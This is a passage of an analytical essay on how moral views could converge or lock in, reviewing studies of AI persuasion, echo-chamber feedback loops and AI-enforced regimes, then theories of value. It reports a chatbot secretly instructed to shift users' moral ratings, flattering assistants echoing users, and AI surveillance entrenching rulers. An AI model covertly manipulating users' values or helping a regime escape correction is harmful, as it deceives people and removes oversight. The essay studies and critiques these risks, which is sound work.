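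Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that this is good news. People with many different goals can be patient. Someone who expects to live for a million years may save for purely selfish reasons, and a sect that expects to rule the world in a thousand years may save too. Patience could also be a moral mistake, if it is right to give future benefits less weight. And there may be too little time for saving to make much difference. After 50 years, the altruists in the example would still own less than 3% of the world's wealth, and people may have made the most important decisions by then.

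Governments can also tax large fortunes, and heirs can spend them. Children don't always keep their parents' values, as the growing number of religiously unaffiliated people shows. Wealth that compounds over centuries therefore favours patient views only if each generation passes on both the money and the outlook.

Other views may spread because they are catchy. Forethought mentions ideas so potent that just considering them makes a person very likely to adopt them. If such an idea also discouraged people from changing their minds again, it would be like an "epistemic black hole". Forethought is discussing non-moral beliefs, such as beliefs about how the world works, but the same could presumably be true of moral beliefs.

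Being catchy and being hard to leave are different properties, and the second can matter more. Suppose that each follower of a catchy view converts people at a rate of 0.2 a year while nearly everyone is still available to convert, and that 10% of followers leave each year. As the view spreads, fewer people remain to convert, and growth stops when the share of followers reaches

1 − (leaving rate ÷ recruiting rate) = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 50%.

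A duller view might have followers who each convert only 0.12 people a year, but lose only 1% of them a year. It would stop growing at about 92% of the population. If the two views compete for the same people, and nobody can hold both, the duller view eventually replaces the catchy one.

That result could be welcome or alarming, depending on why followers stay. They may stay because they still find the view convincing after hearing the objections, or because their families would disown them if they left. The formula doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

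There is no clear historical example of an idea that converts nearly everyone who considers it. By Stark's estimates, even Christianity took 260 years to win over a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, and by then a great many who hadn't converted must have heard of it.

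## How AI systems could make moral views more alike

A single AI system can hold millions of conversations at once, whereas early Christians had to spread their views one conversation at a time. More than a billion people use AI systems each month (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, *Positive Alignment*, 2026), and many of them ask for advice about their families, friends and jobs.

AI could make moral views more alike in four ways. A system might persuade people of a particular view. People might take advice from systems with similar values and come to share those values, even if nobody is trying to persuade them. Developers might train systems on what users believe, so that the systems repeat popular views to users with apparent expert authority. Or a government might use AI to enforce its values and stop anybody from replacing them. Any of these could spread a true view, but the resulting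 agreement is evidence for the view only if the process that produced it is more likely to spread true views than false ones.

### Persuasion

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether one short conversation can change a moral judgement. They analysed data from 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, whose average age was about 23. Each person read descriptions of eight misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated how immoral each was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed each misdeed with a chatbot, speaking aloud and reading its replies.

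For four of the misdeeds, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose between the two at random. For the other four, a different chatbot kept the conversation away from morality. Everyone rated the misdeeds again straight afterwards, and 47 people did so again 14 to 16 days later.

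| What the chatbot did | People | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgement | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgement | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about other things | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The conversations had only small and inconsistent effects on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

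The main worry about this experiment is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. People who give an unusually high or low rating often give a more ordinary one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. The third row of the table can't rule out this explanation, because it averages high and low ratings together and their changes would cancel. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis rules it out, but the experiment would have been more convincing if the chatbot had pushed some people away from the middle.

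Two of their other claims go beyond the data. They say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later didn't differ significantly. They also conclude that people didn't notice the manipulation, on the grounds that people found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone could notice that a chatbot was arguing for a side and still like it.

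Which side the chatbot argued depended only on the person's first rating, not on which view was right. If two people had disagreed about the manager, one rating him 8 and the other 3, the chatbot would have moved their ratings closer together, but their new agreement would not have been evidence about whether nepotism is wrong.

AI persuasion can make people's beliefs more accurate when the evidence favours one side. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. It might have been harder for a chatbot to persuade people of those theories using accurate evidence. But the paper also cites a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time once it had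 basic demographic information about its audience, such as age and education, which helps a persuader whichever side it takes.

Persuasion makes moral views more alike only if most of the persuaders promote the same views. If rival churches and political parties had equally persuasive AI systems, people's views could end up further apart than before.

### Advisers with similar values

People's moral views can also converge because they all ask similar advisers. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums about careers, friendships, and men's and women's lives. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o name the main value behind each option, then grouped the 2,288 values under four headings: exploration and growth, achievement and impact,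 security and stability, and benevolence and connection. They then had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each choose an option in every dilemma.

When values conflicted, all three models favoured benevolence and connection least. Overall, they favoured exploration and growth over security and stability, and roughly as much as achievement and impact. Context also affected their choices, with security favoured more often in the women's forum than in the careers forum.

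These results don't show that the models give too little weight to relationships, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare the models' choices with those of human advisers. People who ask strangers about a friendship are often in a bad one, and a wise friend might also tell them to leave it. The models had to pick one option without explanation, whereas a real adviser could ask questions or suggest a compromise. All three models were also well behind the best available by late 2026.

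The similarity between the models matters more than the particular ranking. Developers train their systems on much of the same text and by similar methods, so a person who gets the same answer from three systems may have little more than one opinion, even if she thinks she has three. Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust a majority more when the extra judges all rely on the same evidence.

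Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied far more than the responses of the language models. They also cite 2023 research which found that training on human feedback moved models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. If models share values because of who rated their answers, they would share them even if the raters were wrong.

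Developers also choose some values deliberately, by training a system to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Tomašev and colleagues extend their mathematical model and find that values set by a developer keep making people's values more alike even when people have little influence on one another. Even a weak influence could have a large effect over time. If everybody moved 5% of the way towards the same adviser's values each year, and nothing pushed them apart, their differences would shrink to 36% of the original size in 20 years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). They would converge on whatever values the developer had given the adviser. They would be much more likely to converge on the truth if the adviser only pointed out mistakes they could recognise for themselves, as optimists about AI-assisted reflection hope.

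### Feedback between systems and users

Even an AI with no values of its own to pass on could produce agreement by repeating what its users believed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which users trust the AI, the AI learns from users, and neither accounts for the fact that the other's opinion already reflects their own.

#### The model

Suppose 100 people and one AI are trying to estimate a quantity. Everyone repeatedly takes measurements that contain random errors. Each person keeps a private average of her own measurements, and also an overall belief that takes account of what the AI last reported. The AI combines everybody's overall beliefs and reports the result back. The people don't talk to each other.

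Write p for the confidence that a person gets from her own measurements, q for her overall confidence, P for the confidence the AI gets from its own measurements, and Q for its overall confidence. (Confidence here is the reciprocal of the variance, so it rises as measurements accumulate.) At each step,

new q = p + λ₂Q

new Q = P + λ₁ × (the sum of everybody's q).

The two λs are trust weights. If λ₂ is 1, people take the AI's stated confidence at face value, and if it is 0.1, they count only a tenth of it. Likewise, λ₁ is the fraction of each person's stated confidence that the AI counts. A person's new estimate is a weighted average of her private average, with weight p, and the AI's estimate, with weight λ₂Q.

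Under these rules, she counts her own evidence twice, because the AI's report includes what she told the AI earlier. She then gives the AI a more confident opinion, which it passes on to everyone, and they all count it again. The rules would be reasonable if the AI's report were independent evidence.

To see when this gets out of hand, suppose each of the 100 people starts with one unit of confidence. The AI adds these up to get 100λ₁ units, and each person then counts 100λ₁λ₂ of them. If that is more than one, everybody gets back more confidence than they put in, although nobody has learned anything. With N participants, counting the AI, beliefs lock in when

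(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

When N is 101 and both weights are 0.1, the left side is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is exactly the threshold, where people become overconfident but their beliefs still approach the truth. With weights of 0.09, the left side is 0.81, so the echoes die away and each piece of evidence counts about five times. With weights of 0.11, it is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% on every round trip, or about 14,000-fold in 50, and new measurements soon make no difference.

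As printed, the theorem is that people's *private averages* fail to reach the truth. This can't be right, because a private average contains only a person's own measurements and gets closer to the truth as those measurements accumulate, regardless of what the AI reports. The proof is about people's overall beliefs. Someone could therefore escape the error by setting aside everything the AI had told her and looking only at her own evidence.

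The error may also be small. The theorem shows only that locked-in beliefs will not be exactly right. With weights of 0.11, each step's measurements count for about 9% less than those of the step before, so the first 25 steps determine roughly 90% of the final belief. But 100 people take measurements in each of those steps, and their errors mostly cancel. The equations imply that the final error is typically only 2% or 3% of the error in a single measurement. Lock-in is much more dangerous if the early measurements share a bias, or if important evidence arrives late. For example, if people had settled on a view of digital minds before anyone had built one, experience with real ones would hardly change that view.

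The threshold may also look easier to cross than it is, because the AI *adds up* people's confidence. If it averaged instead, λ₁ would be 1/100, and beliefs would lock in only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that people treated the AI as more confident than it claimed to be. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

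#### If there is no moral fact to measure

The model assumes there is a true value that people can measure. A moral realist might treat intuitions as measurements of moral truth. But the average of people's private intuitions reaches the truth only if their errors cancel out, and those intuitions may share a bias. In that case, people could hold false moral views even without AI.

If there is no moral fact, it makes no sense to say that the group has settled on a false value. But people would still become more and more certain of whatever view the loop happened to amplify, and less willing to reconsider it, because neither equation for confidence depends on the truth.

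An antirealist who appeals to idealised reflection could object to this, because reflection may lead different people to different views. If it does, a loop that gives everyone the same belief would make most people wrong by their own standards. Qiu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because everyone in it is measuring the same thing.

#### The simulation

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and also an "authority" whom the people consulted. The authority learned its opinions from the group, but the people's instructions described it as an expert. The simulated people discussed four claims from a Reddit debating forum:

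- Public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election.
- Population decline is a great thing for future generations.
- *Citizens United*, the US Supreme Court's decision on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics.
- Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at the two ends. On all four topics, opinions gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, opinions started out split between two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

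The equations predict a different result. Double counting makes people too sure of a view near their early average, but it doesn't move a balanced group to an extreme. Something else must have caused that shift, and the instructions are a likely cause. They required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, without calling the issue complex. The same language model also simulated every person, so any bias it had towards one side would have affected the whole group. The simulation shows that agreement can arise in this way, but it is weak evidence of how 100 real people would behave.

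#### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree of increasingly general clusters, and selected the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on the smallest cluster that contains two randomly chosen concepts. It runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

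If the loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after each update to a model trained on newer human data. On the main measure, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that diversity may rise when people discover more uses for a chatbot.

The evidence about updates is more consistent. The trend on the main measure turned downwards after all three updates that could be studied. After one of them, though, an alternative measure, the variety of topics, rose by an amount that narrowly missed statistical significance.

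Qiu and colleagues then compared each of the most active 1% of users before and after updates. On the main measure, each update was associated with a fall in diversity of about 0.11 standard deviations (of the variation the analysis left unexplained), which could be chance (p = 0.07). Two other measures of value-laden diversity fell by similar amounts, and those falls were statistically significant. The remaining three measures each fell by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

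These effects are small, and they measure changes in what people talked about rather than in what they believed. Someone who starts asking only about abortion would count as less diverse even if none of her views had changed. A new version of the model may also be better at some tasks than others, which would change what people use it for. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The conversations are also from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when people relied on AI for far less.

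### What could keep views apart

Developers could give each person an assistant that learns only that person's values. Qiu and colleagues reply that this only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. But the small ones seem harder to create under their threshold. With one user and one AI, N − 1 is 1, so the product of the two trust weights must exceed 1. At least one of the two must then treat the other's opinions as more certain than the other claims they are. A flattering assistant might do this by repeating its user's tentative opinion back as an obvious truth.

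Tomašev and colleagues studied personal assistants in more detail. In their model, each person's values are a point in space, and another point, which moves, represents the values that would serve her best in present conditions. She learns from experience and so moves towards that point. Her assistant keeps a record of her values, and its influence draws her towards the record. Because the assistant builds the record from her past, it holds her back. If conditions change at a steady speed and we ignore other people's influence, she stays behind them by a distance of

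(speed ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ r),

where w is how fast she learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and r is how fast it updates its record. With the standard settings in the paper (speed 0.002, w = 0.05, and α and r both 0.1), she is 0.04 units behind without an assistant and 0.08 with one. If α rises to 0.5, she is 0.24 units behind.

A sudden change can be worse. In one simulation, people with weak assistants soon recovered from a large shock, while people with strong ones remained stuck with outdated values. Those who were stuck kept using their assistants because use depended on how well an assistant matched its user, and both were outdated in the same way. Assistants that updated their records faster, or reduced their influence when conditions changed, did much less harm.

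In this model, assistants that tie people to their own pasts only delay convergence. If two people's circumstances call for opposite values, +1 and −1, and they influence each other as strongly as they learn from experience, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓. Stronger influence brings them closer to 0, which suits neither of them. The assistants don't change where they settle, because each assistant's record eventually matches its user and the pull toward the past disappears.

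Another assumption of the model is that people should adapt to present conditions. Suppose cruelty becomes advantageous. People who adapted quickly would become cruel, and an assistant that reminded them of their old values would help them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A personal assistant therefore reflects its user's past values, which may be better or worse than the values around her.

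Advisers with different training would do more to keep people's moral views diverse. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at rival AI companies, want communities to customise their own systems under many separate centres of oversight. They worry that a system designed to help people flourish could contain hidden moral assumptions and push its users towards a limited set of values. Their paper proposes this approach but doesn't test whether communities would use the freedom well. A strict sect could customise an assistant so that its members never heard a good objection to its beliefs. Having several AI companies also doesn't seem to be enough to keep views diverse, since models from three of them favoured much the same values when given the Reddit dilemmas.

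Finally, people and AI systems can learn from sources outside the loop. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire without human data, but leave open how strong these influences are. For moral questions, an outside source might be testimony from people harmed by a practice, or the judgement a user forms before asking AI for advice. If developers trained systems only on judgements that people had formed without AI, the loop would not cause anyone's evidence to be counted twice. Such judgements will become harder to find as people consult AI about more things and from an earlier age.

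### AI-enforced institutions

AI can also affect which values survive by controlling what people do. Ao and Wu (2026) argue in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that a rule could worsen people's values even if it makes everyone behave better.

In one model, people meet in pairs and use AI agents to act for them. Each side can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides cooperate. Nobody can see which type the other person is, so conditional cooperators will cooperate only if they think the other side is at least 50% likely to do so. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, everybody defects.

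If a "moral AI" that can't defect is also available, and each side can see which AI the other has chosen, a conditional cooperator who picks the moral AI shows that she will cooperate, and other conditional cooperators cooperate too. This works whenever conditional cooperators are more than a sixth of the population.

Selfish people can also see the commitment and take advantage of it. Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 70% of them, or 28% of the whole population, use the moral AI. A selfish person then gets an average of 0.28 × 5 + 0.72 × 1 = 2.12, while a conditional cooperator gets about 1.31, not counting the extra satisfaction. If more successful preferences spread, selfishness grows until only a sixth of the population are conditional cooperators. At that point nobody chooses the moral AI and everyone defects. Without the moral AI, everyone would have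 defected from the start, but 40% of people would have remained conditional cooperators.

The moral AI makes people more alike because selfishness brings material success, whether or not selfishness is right. The result is purely theoretical, and it depends on preferences spreading when they bring such success. That spread may take generations, and people often admire and imitate those who make sacrifices.

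The outcome also depends on whether people can refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't use the moral AI. If they can, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses it, everybody gets 3, and selfishness has no advantage. Selfish people would then act just like the others without sharing their values. But Ao and Wu show that there are also equilibria in which selfish people still do better.

#### How a regime might stop itself from ending

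People in this model choose their AI freely. A government could instead impose one and use it to block the usual ways regimes and doctrines end.

Many regimes fall because the people who enforce their orders stop obeying. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI-controlled weapons and police might not refuse such orders. Strikes would also be less effective if machines did most of the work. A ruler who didn't need people's labour or taxes would have less reason to keep them content.

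Revolts depend on people discovering that others share their discontent. In Timur Kuran's account, one person who objects openly can lead a second and then a third to do the same, but only if they hear the objection. An AI system that read every message could find the first objector before anyone else did.

Regimes also change when leaders die and their successors have other ideas. Advanced medicine might keep a ruler alive indefinitely, or a ruler might leave an AI in charge with instructions to go on applying his values. Doctrines could become equally hard to change. The Mormon Church was able to give up polygamy because its president could announce a new revelation. An AI with the final say on doctrine and instructions to follow the founders' views could reject any such announcement. AI tutors could teach those views to each new generation.

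If all this worked, the regime's values would stay as accurate as they were when it fixed them. Its founders might have reasoned well and been right about a great deal, but nobody could correct their mistakes.

Each step is speculative, and so is their combination. No government has ever run such a system. It would need AI that kept following the same instructions for centuries, even in situations the founders never imagined, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. The AI would have to interpret vague instructions, so doctrine could still drift, while precise instructions might produce disasters the regime couldn't stop. Anyone who learned how to alter the instructions could also take over the whole state without having to win over an army. And a regime that controlled only part of the world could still lose a war.

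Removing most of the ways a regime can end would make it last longer, but not forever. Suppose a regime can end in five independent ways, each with a 1% chance per year. It would last about 20 years on average. If AI removed four of them, it would last about 100 years on average. To last forever, the regime would have to remove the fifth as well and prevent all five from returning.

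## How to judge a shared but mistaken set of values

If a regime locked in its values for thousands of years and everyone living under it sincerely agreed with them, the result could be a catastrophe, a disappointment or no loss at all. That depends on what makes values mistaken and how much is lost when they are.

### Three standards of error

A society's shared values can be mistaken in three senses. They can conflict with independent moral truths, if there are any. They can be values that the society's members would reject after idealised reflection, or that the person judging the society would reject. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that antirealists read "the correct view" as what they themselves would prefer after ideal reflection. On this reading, they would judge a society by their own reflection rather than its members'.

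Whether shared values count as mistaken can depend on the standard used to judge them. Suppose everyone on a planet believes that the best life is one of quiet contentment, and they have given up science, ambition and most art. Nobody is in pain, and anyone may argue for another way of life, though no one wants to. They would keep this view however long they reflected. Ruth, who lives elsewhere, would conclude after just as much reflection that a life without discovery is stunted. The inhabitants are seriously mistaken by the standard of her reflection, but not by that of their own. If there are independent moral truths, either side could be right about them, or neither.

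In a variant of this case, the inhabitants would abandon their view if they read their ancestors' books, but nobody has opened those books for centuries. Their values are then also mistaken by the standard of their own reflection, although the inhabitants are as contented and unanimous as before. So neither contentment nor unanimity shows whether a society has gone wrong.

If Ruth is an antirealist, she can still say that the society's values are wrong by her standards, wish they were different and try to change them, even when no book would change the inhabitants' minds. But she can't say that the inhabitants have overlooked anything, and she has no argument that would move them. Critics find this too weak. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", an emperor who wants above all to make others suffer, and who would still want this after every error in his facts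 or logic was corrected. Most people feel that he is getting something wrong, not just that they would like to stop him. An antirealist has to say that this feeling is a very strong form of opposition.

A realist can say that Caligula is missing a truth, but she has to explain how she knows it. Her evidence is what seems right to her after careful thought, and an antirealist relies on much the same thing, so in practice both will judge a society by their own best reflection. But if ten billion careful people disagree with Ruth, she should worry more if she is a realist than if she is an antirealist.

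People can also be wrong about what they would conclude on reflection, since nobody has finished reflecting. At Tremlett's symposium, Michael St Jules was nearly certain that creating a happy being has no value in itself. As a subjectivist, he meant only that he expected to go on thinking so. OscarD found this confidence puzzling, because human minds are weak compared with the minds that could exist, and our descendants' views on population might be quite different. A civilisation that left the galaxies empty would have made no mistake by St Jules's own standards if he is right about what he would conclude, but it might have made an enormous one if he is wrong.

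People who judge the world by their own values already tend to find it deeply flawed, but for incompatible reasons. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that opponents of abortion see over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, socialists see a world run by capitalists, and many religious people see most of humanity following the wrong faith. If everyone came to agree with one of these groups, the change would end a catastrophe by that group's current values and make one total by the current values of some of the others.

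### What makes an error worse

Some mistaken values lead people to leave good things undone, and others lead them to do harm, which is usually worse. In unpublished work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill personally estimates that bads such as suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If a society puts 20% of its resources into causing suffering and the rest into causing equally intense happiness, then at a weight of 4 the suffering cancels out all the happiness (4 × 0.2 = 0.8). If it had wasted the 20% instead, it would still have achieved 80% of what it could. At a weight of 10, putting about 9% of its resources into suffering would be enough to cancel out the happiness.

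People can disagree about whether a given world contains an omission or a harm. Suppose one world has a trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 1 each, and another has 10 billion people with 50 each. A total utilitarian adds up all the wellbeing and prefers the larger world, by 1 trillion to 500 billion. Defenders of a "critical level" count only the wellbeing above some positive threshold in each life, and subtract any shortfall. With a threshold of 2, the larger world scores minus 1 trillion and the smaller one plus 480 billion. A civilisation that converged on total utilitarianism might therefore fill the galaxies with lives that make things worse, if there is a critical level.

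It also matters how many beings an error affects and for how long. A society that cares less about later years may not notice that its error is lasting. If it values each year 2% less than the year before, it would accept a loss of one unit of value every year forever, starting 300 years from now, in exchange for a gain of an eighth of a unit today. If all years count equally, that loss adds up to nearly a million units over a million years.

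An error does less damage if people can find and undo it. They need evidence, the freedom to discuss it, institutions that can still change, and a motive to look for mistakes. People who want the good *de dicto*, meaning they want whatever is in fact good, have that motive. Others may correct an error only by luck or because it harms their own interests.

The *de dicto* motive is also risky. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a society obsessed with avoiding moral error could become overbearing or paranoid, and lose the freedom it needs to make progress. Such a society might also act too readily on a bad argument. If clever philosophers persuaded everyone that blissful machines should replace humanity, parents who simply loved their children would still hesitate, and that hesitation would prevent a great loss if the philosophers were wrong.

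#### Ignoring animals

A society that treats its own members well but gives no weight to the suffering of animals makes an error that severely harms a huge number of beings. According to Forethought, by 2025 people were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering involved may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

This error might be fairly easy to correct, however. Animals can't argue their case, but their behaviour and nervous systems provide plenty of evidence that they feel pain. At Tremlett's symposium, OscarD argued that factory farming persists because ending it would require some sacrifice. He expects that once hardly anyone eats animals, people will no longer have their own behaviour to excuse and will come to see today's farms as terrible. If so, cheap meat substitutes could correct the error even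 among people with little interest in what is best. But those people might remain indifferent to animals in other settings, and stock new planets with wildlife without considering how the animals would fare.

#### Minds that enjoy servitude

A society that designs digital minds to enjoy serving it is harder to judge. If wellbeing consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, the minds may be doing very well. But owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if the being likes it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that death may be bad in itself, so switching off minds when they finish a task could be wrong on an enormous scale. Digital beings would probably far outnumber biological ones, so small wrongs to each of them could together outweigh everything that happens to humans.

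The society's own reflection is a poor standard here. Engineers who can make a mind enjoy its work could perhaps also make it approve of that work however long it reflected. If the minds count as members of the society, its members would still endorse its values after reflection only because the engineers had arranged it. For the same reason, the minds' testimony would be worthless as evidence, so somebody else would have to work out the objection by argument.

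Giving digital minds full political rights isn't clearly safe either, because they could multiply quickly and soon outvote everyone else. Anyone who thinks human values have special importance might see the result as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

#### Pleasure without preferences

Finally, a society might pursue pleasure when what matters is that people get what they want. At first the error does little harm, because most people want to enjoy themselves. With advanced technology, the two goals diverge. Forethought suggests that lives designed purely for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences. Such lives would contain no suffering, but they would also contain little of what matters, because people would have hardly any wants left to satisfy.

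How much this society has lost depends on whether it is good to create new wants and then satisfy them. If it is, the society has missed nearly everything of value. St Jules thinks it isn't, and on his view beings who want nothing have no complaint, although the society may have wronged earlier people by overriding what *they* wanted. Either way, people in perfect bliss with few wants would have little reason to ask whether they had made a mistake. Their error may well last longer than that of the society that ignores animals, even though their society is much kinder.

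### Adding goods and multiplying them

The cost of an error also depends on how different goods combine. Suppose that a future's value depends on five factors, such as happiness, autonomy, diversity, knowledge and fairness, and that a society achieves half of what it could on each. If value is the average of the factors, the society achieves 50% of the attainable value. If value is their product, it achieves

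0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%.

Because the factors are multiplied, a single low score reduces the total much more than it would reduce an average. A society that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on the fifth has an average of 82% but a product of only 10%.

MacAskill and Moorhouse support the multiplicative model by analogy with a person who has good health, money and close friends but suffers from severe depression. That one problem might make the person's overall wellbeing closer to a typical person's than to that of the people whose lives go best. This is plausible, but a typical life is still well worth living, so the analogy is evidence that a single flaw can cause a large loss, but not that it can cause a near-total one.

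They also calculate the product of the five scores if each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The expected product is about 3%. Three-quarters of futures score below 3.4%, and only one in a thousand reaches 48%. The best feasible future, a one-in-ten-thousand outcome, would score about 64% in this model, so the expected product is about 5% of that.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If one underlying cause, such as how carefully people reason, instead gives all five the same score, each factor is as likely to go badly as before. But the expected product rises from 3% to 17%, and the chance that it exceeds one half rises from less than 0.1% to about 13%. This fits Carl Shulman's point that most of what is worth working for lies in worlds where people get things right systematically.

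The result also depends on how much value a complete failure on one factor removes. If it removes only half, each multiplier runs from 0.5 to 1, and the expected product is 0.75⁵, or about 24%.

Some goods seem to multiply, so that if one is missing, the others lose most of their value. If a civilisation's digital minds turned out not to be conscious, for example, they would have no happiness, and their friendships would be worth little. Other goods seem to add value more separately, since a world without great music could still contain plenty of love. The errors most likely to destroy nearly everything of value are therefore those about conditions that all the other goods depend on.

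### Whether value has a ceiling

On a linear theory, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. A society could then share excellent values about how to treat one another and still miss out on almost all possible value because it stayed in one solar system. Even if it settled all 10²² stars within reach, it could miss out on most of the value by using them in ordinary ways, if the best uses are far better.

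MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are, and cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt he meant it literally. These reports are weak evidence about the value of possible experiences, because intense experiences can fail to be good and people may misremember their best moments.

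Someone who thinks that a common-sense utopia achieves most of what matters needs value to have a ceiling. To see how this changes the cost of an error, let one unit of good be a happy society around one star, and let the value of *g* units be

1 − 2^(−g).

One star then gets halfway to the ceiling, two get three-quarters of the way, and ten get 99.9%. We can either subtract bads from goods and apply the formula to what is left, or apply the formula to goods and bads separately and then subtract. The table gives each future's value as a share of the best possible.

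| Theory | One happy star system and nothing else | Every reachable star happy, except one full of suffering | Every reachable star happy, except ten full of suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 part in 10²² | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Ceiling, bads subtracted first | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

So on a linear theory the worst mistake is for civilization to stay small, but if goods and bads count separately, the worst mistake is to allow even a tiny amount of suffering. Using one star in 10²² to cause harm is like a world with $400 trillion of wealth spending four millionths of a cent on it. If there is also no limit to how bad suffering can be, which MacAskill and Moorhouse find plausible, a few more such stars would make the whole future worse than extinction.

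Subtracting the bads first avoids this, and on the resulting theory, many different futures are nearly as good as the best. But the theory has odd results. If a million galaxies of suffering were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, the future's total value would be zero, the same as extinction, yet adding one happy star system would raise it to half the maximum. If there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad, a small chance of a terrible future can also outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so extinction may look attractive.

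It also matters what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so the theory is again linear in practice. The theory avoids this only if the ceiling applies to the *difference* that humanity makes. But then it can rank one option above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

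Linear theories have serious difficulties too. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen noted that the standard axioms of expected utility, when naturally extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, require value to be bounded. MacAskill agreed. Mogensen also observed that a ceiling on value could be so high that the best futures would still be many times better than the default. MacAskill replied that people believe in a ceiling because of common-sense intuitions, which imply a low one.

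Lukas Gloor defended common-sense utopia without using a formula. He said most people's goals don't take many resources, so such a world would give people alive now most of what they want for themselves and their loved ones. He didn't want other considerations to outweigh this. On his approach, an error that cut short the lives of existing people would be a great loss, and leaving distant galaxies empty only a small one.

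Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect the intuition behind such views is partly an illusion. People often think their lives would be nearly perfect if they got one more thing, but once they get it, they want something else. People living in a common-sense utopia might likewise see much more room for improvement in it than we do. This could explain why someone would have the intuition even if it were false, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

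MacAskill told the symposium in March 2025 that he had no positive view he was excited about. A year later he proposed one in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with philosopher Christian Tarsney. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticizes the proposal, describes it as a map of all possible kinds of experience. Each life lights up the region for its kind, and further lives of that kind add less and less light until the region can get no brighter.

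If something like this is right, converging on a single ideal way of life would be a serious mistake, however good that life was, because most other kinds of value would never be realized. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that one person's tiny but novel pleasure could then count for more than perfect bliss for a great many people, if enough others had already experienced that kind of bliss.

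### What a chance of correction is worth

So far the errors have had a fixed cost. If people may later correct an error, its expected cost can be much lower. Suppose that a society achieves 20% of the attainable value per century, and that it lasts for 1,000 centuries. If its values are locked in, it averages 20%. Now give it a 1% chance in each century of moving to the right view for good. On average it waits about 100 centuries, and then achieves 100% for the remaining 900:

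(100 × 20% + 900 × 100%) / 1,000 = 92%.

| Chance of correction per century | Average share of attainable value |
|---|---|
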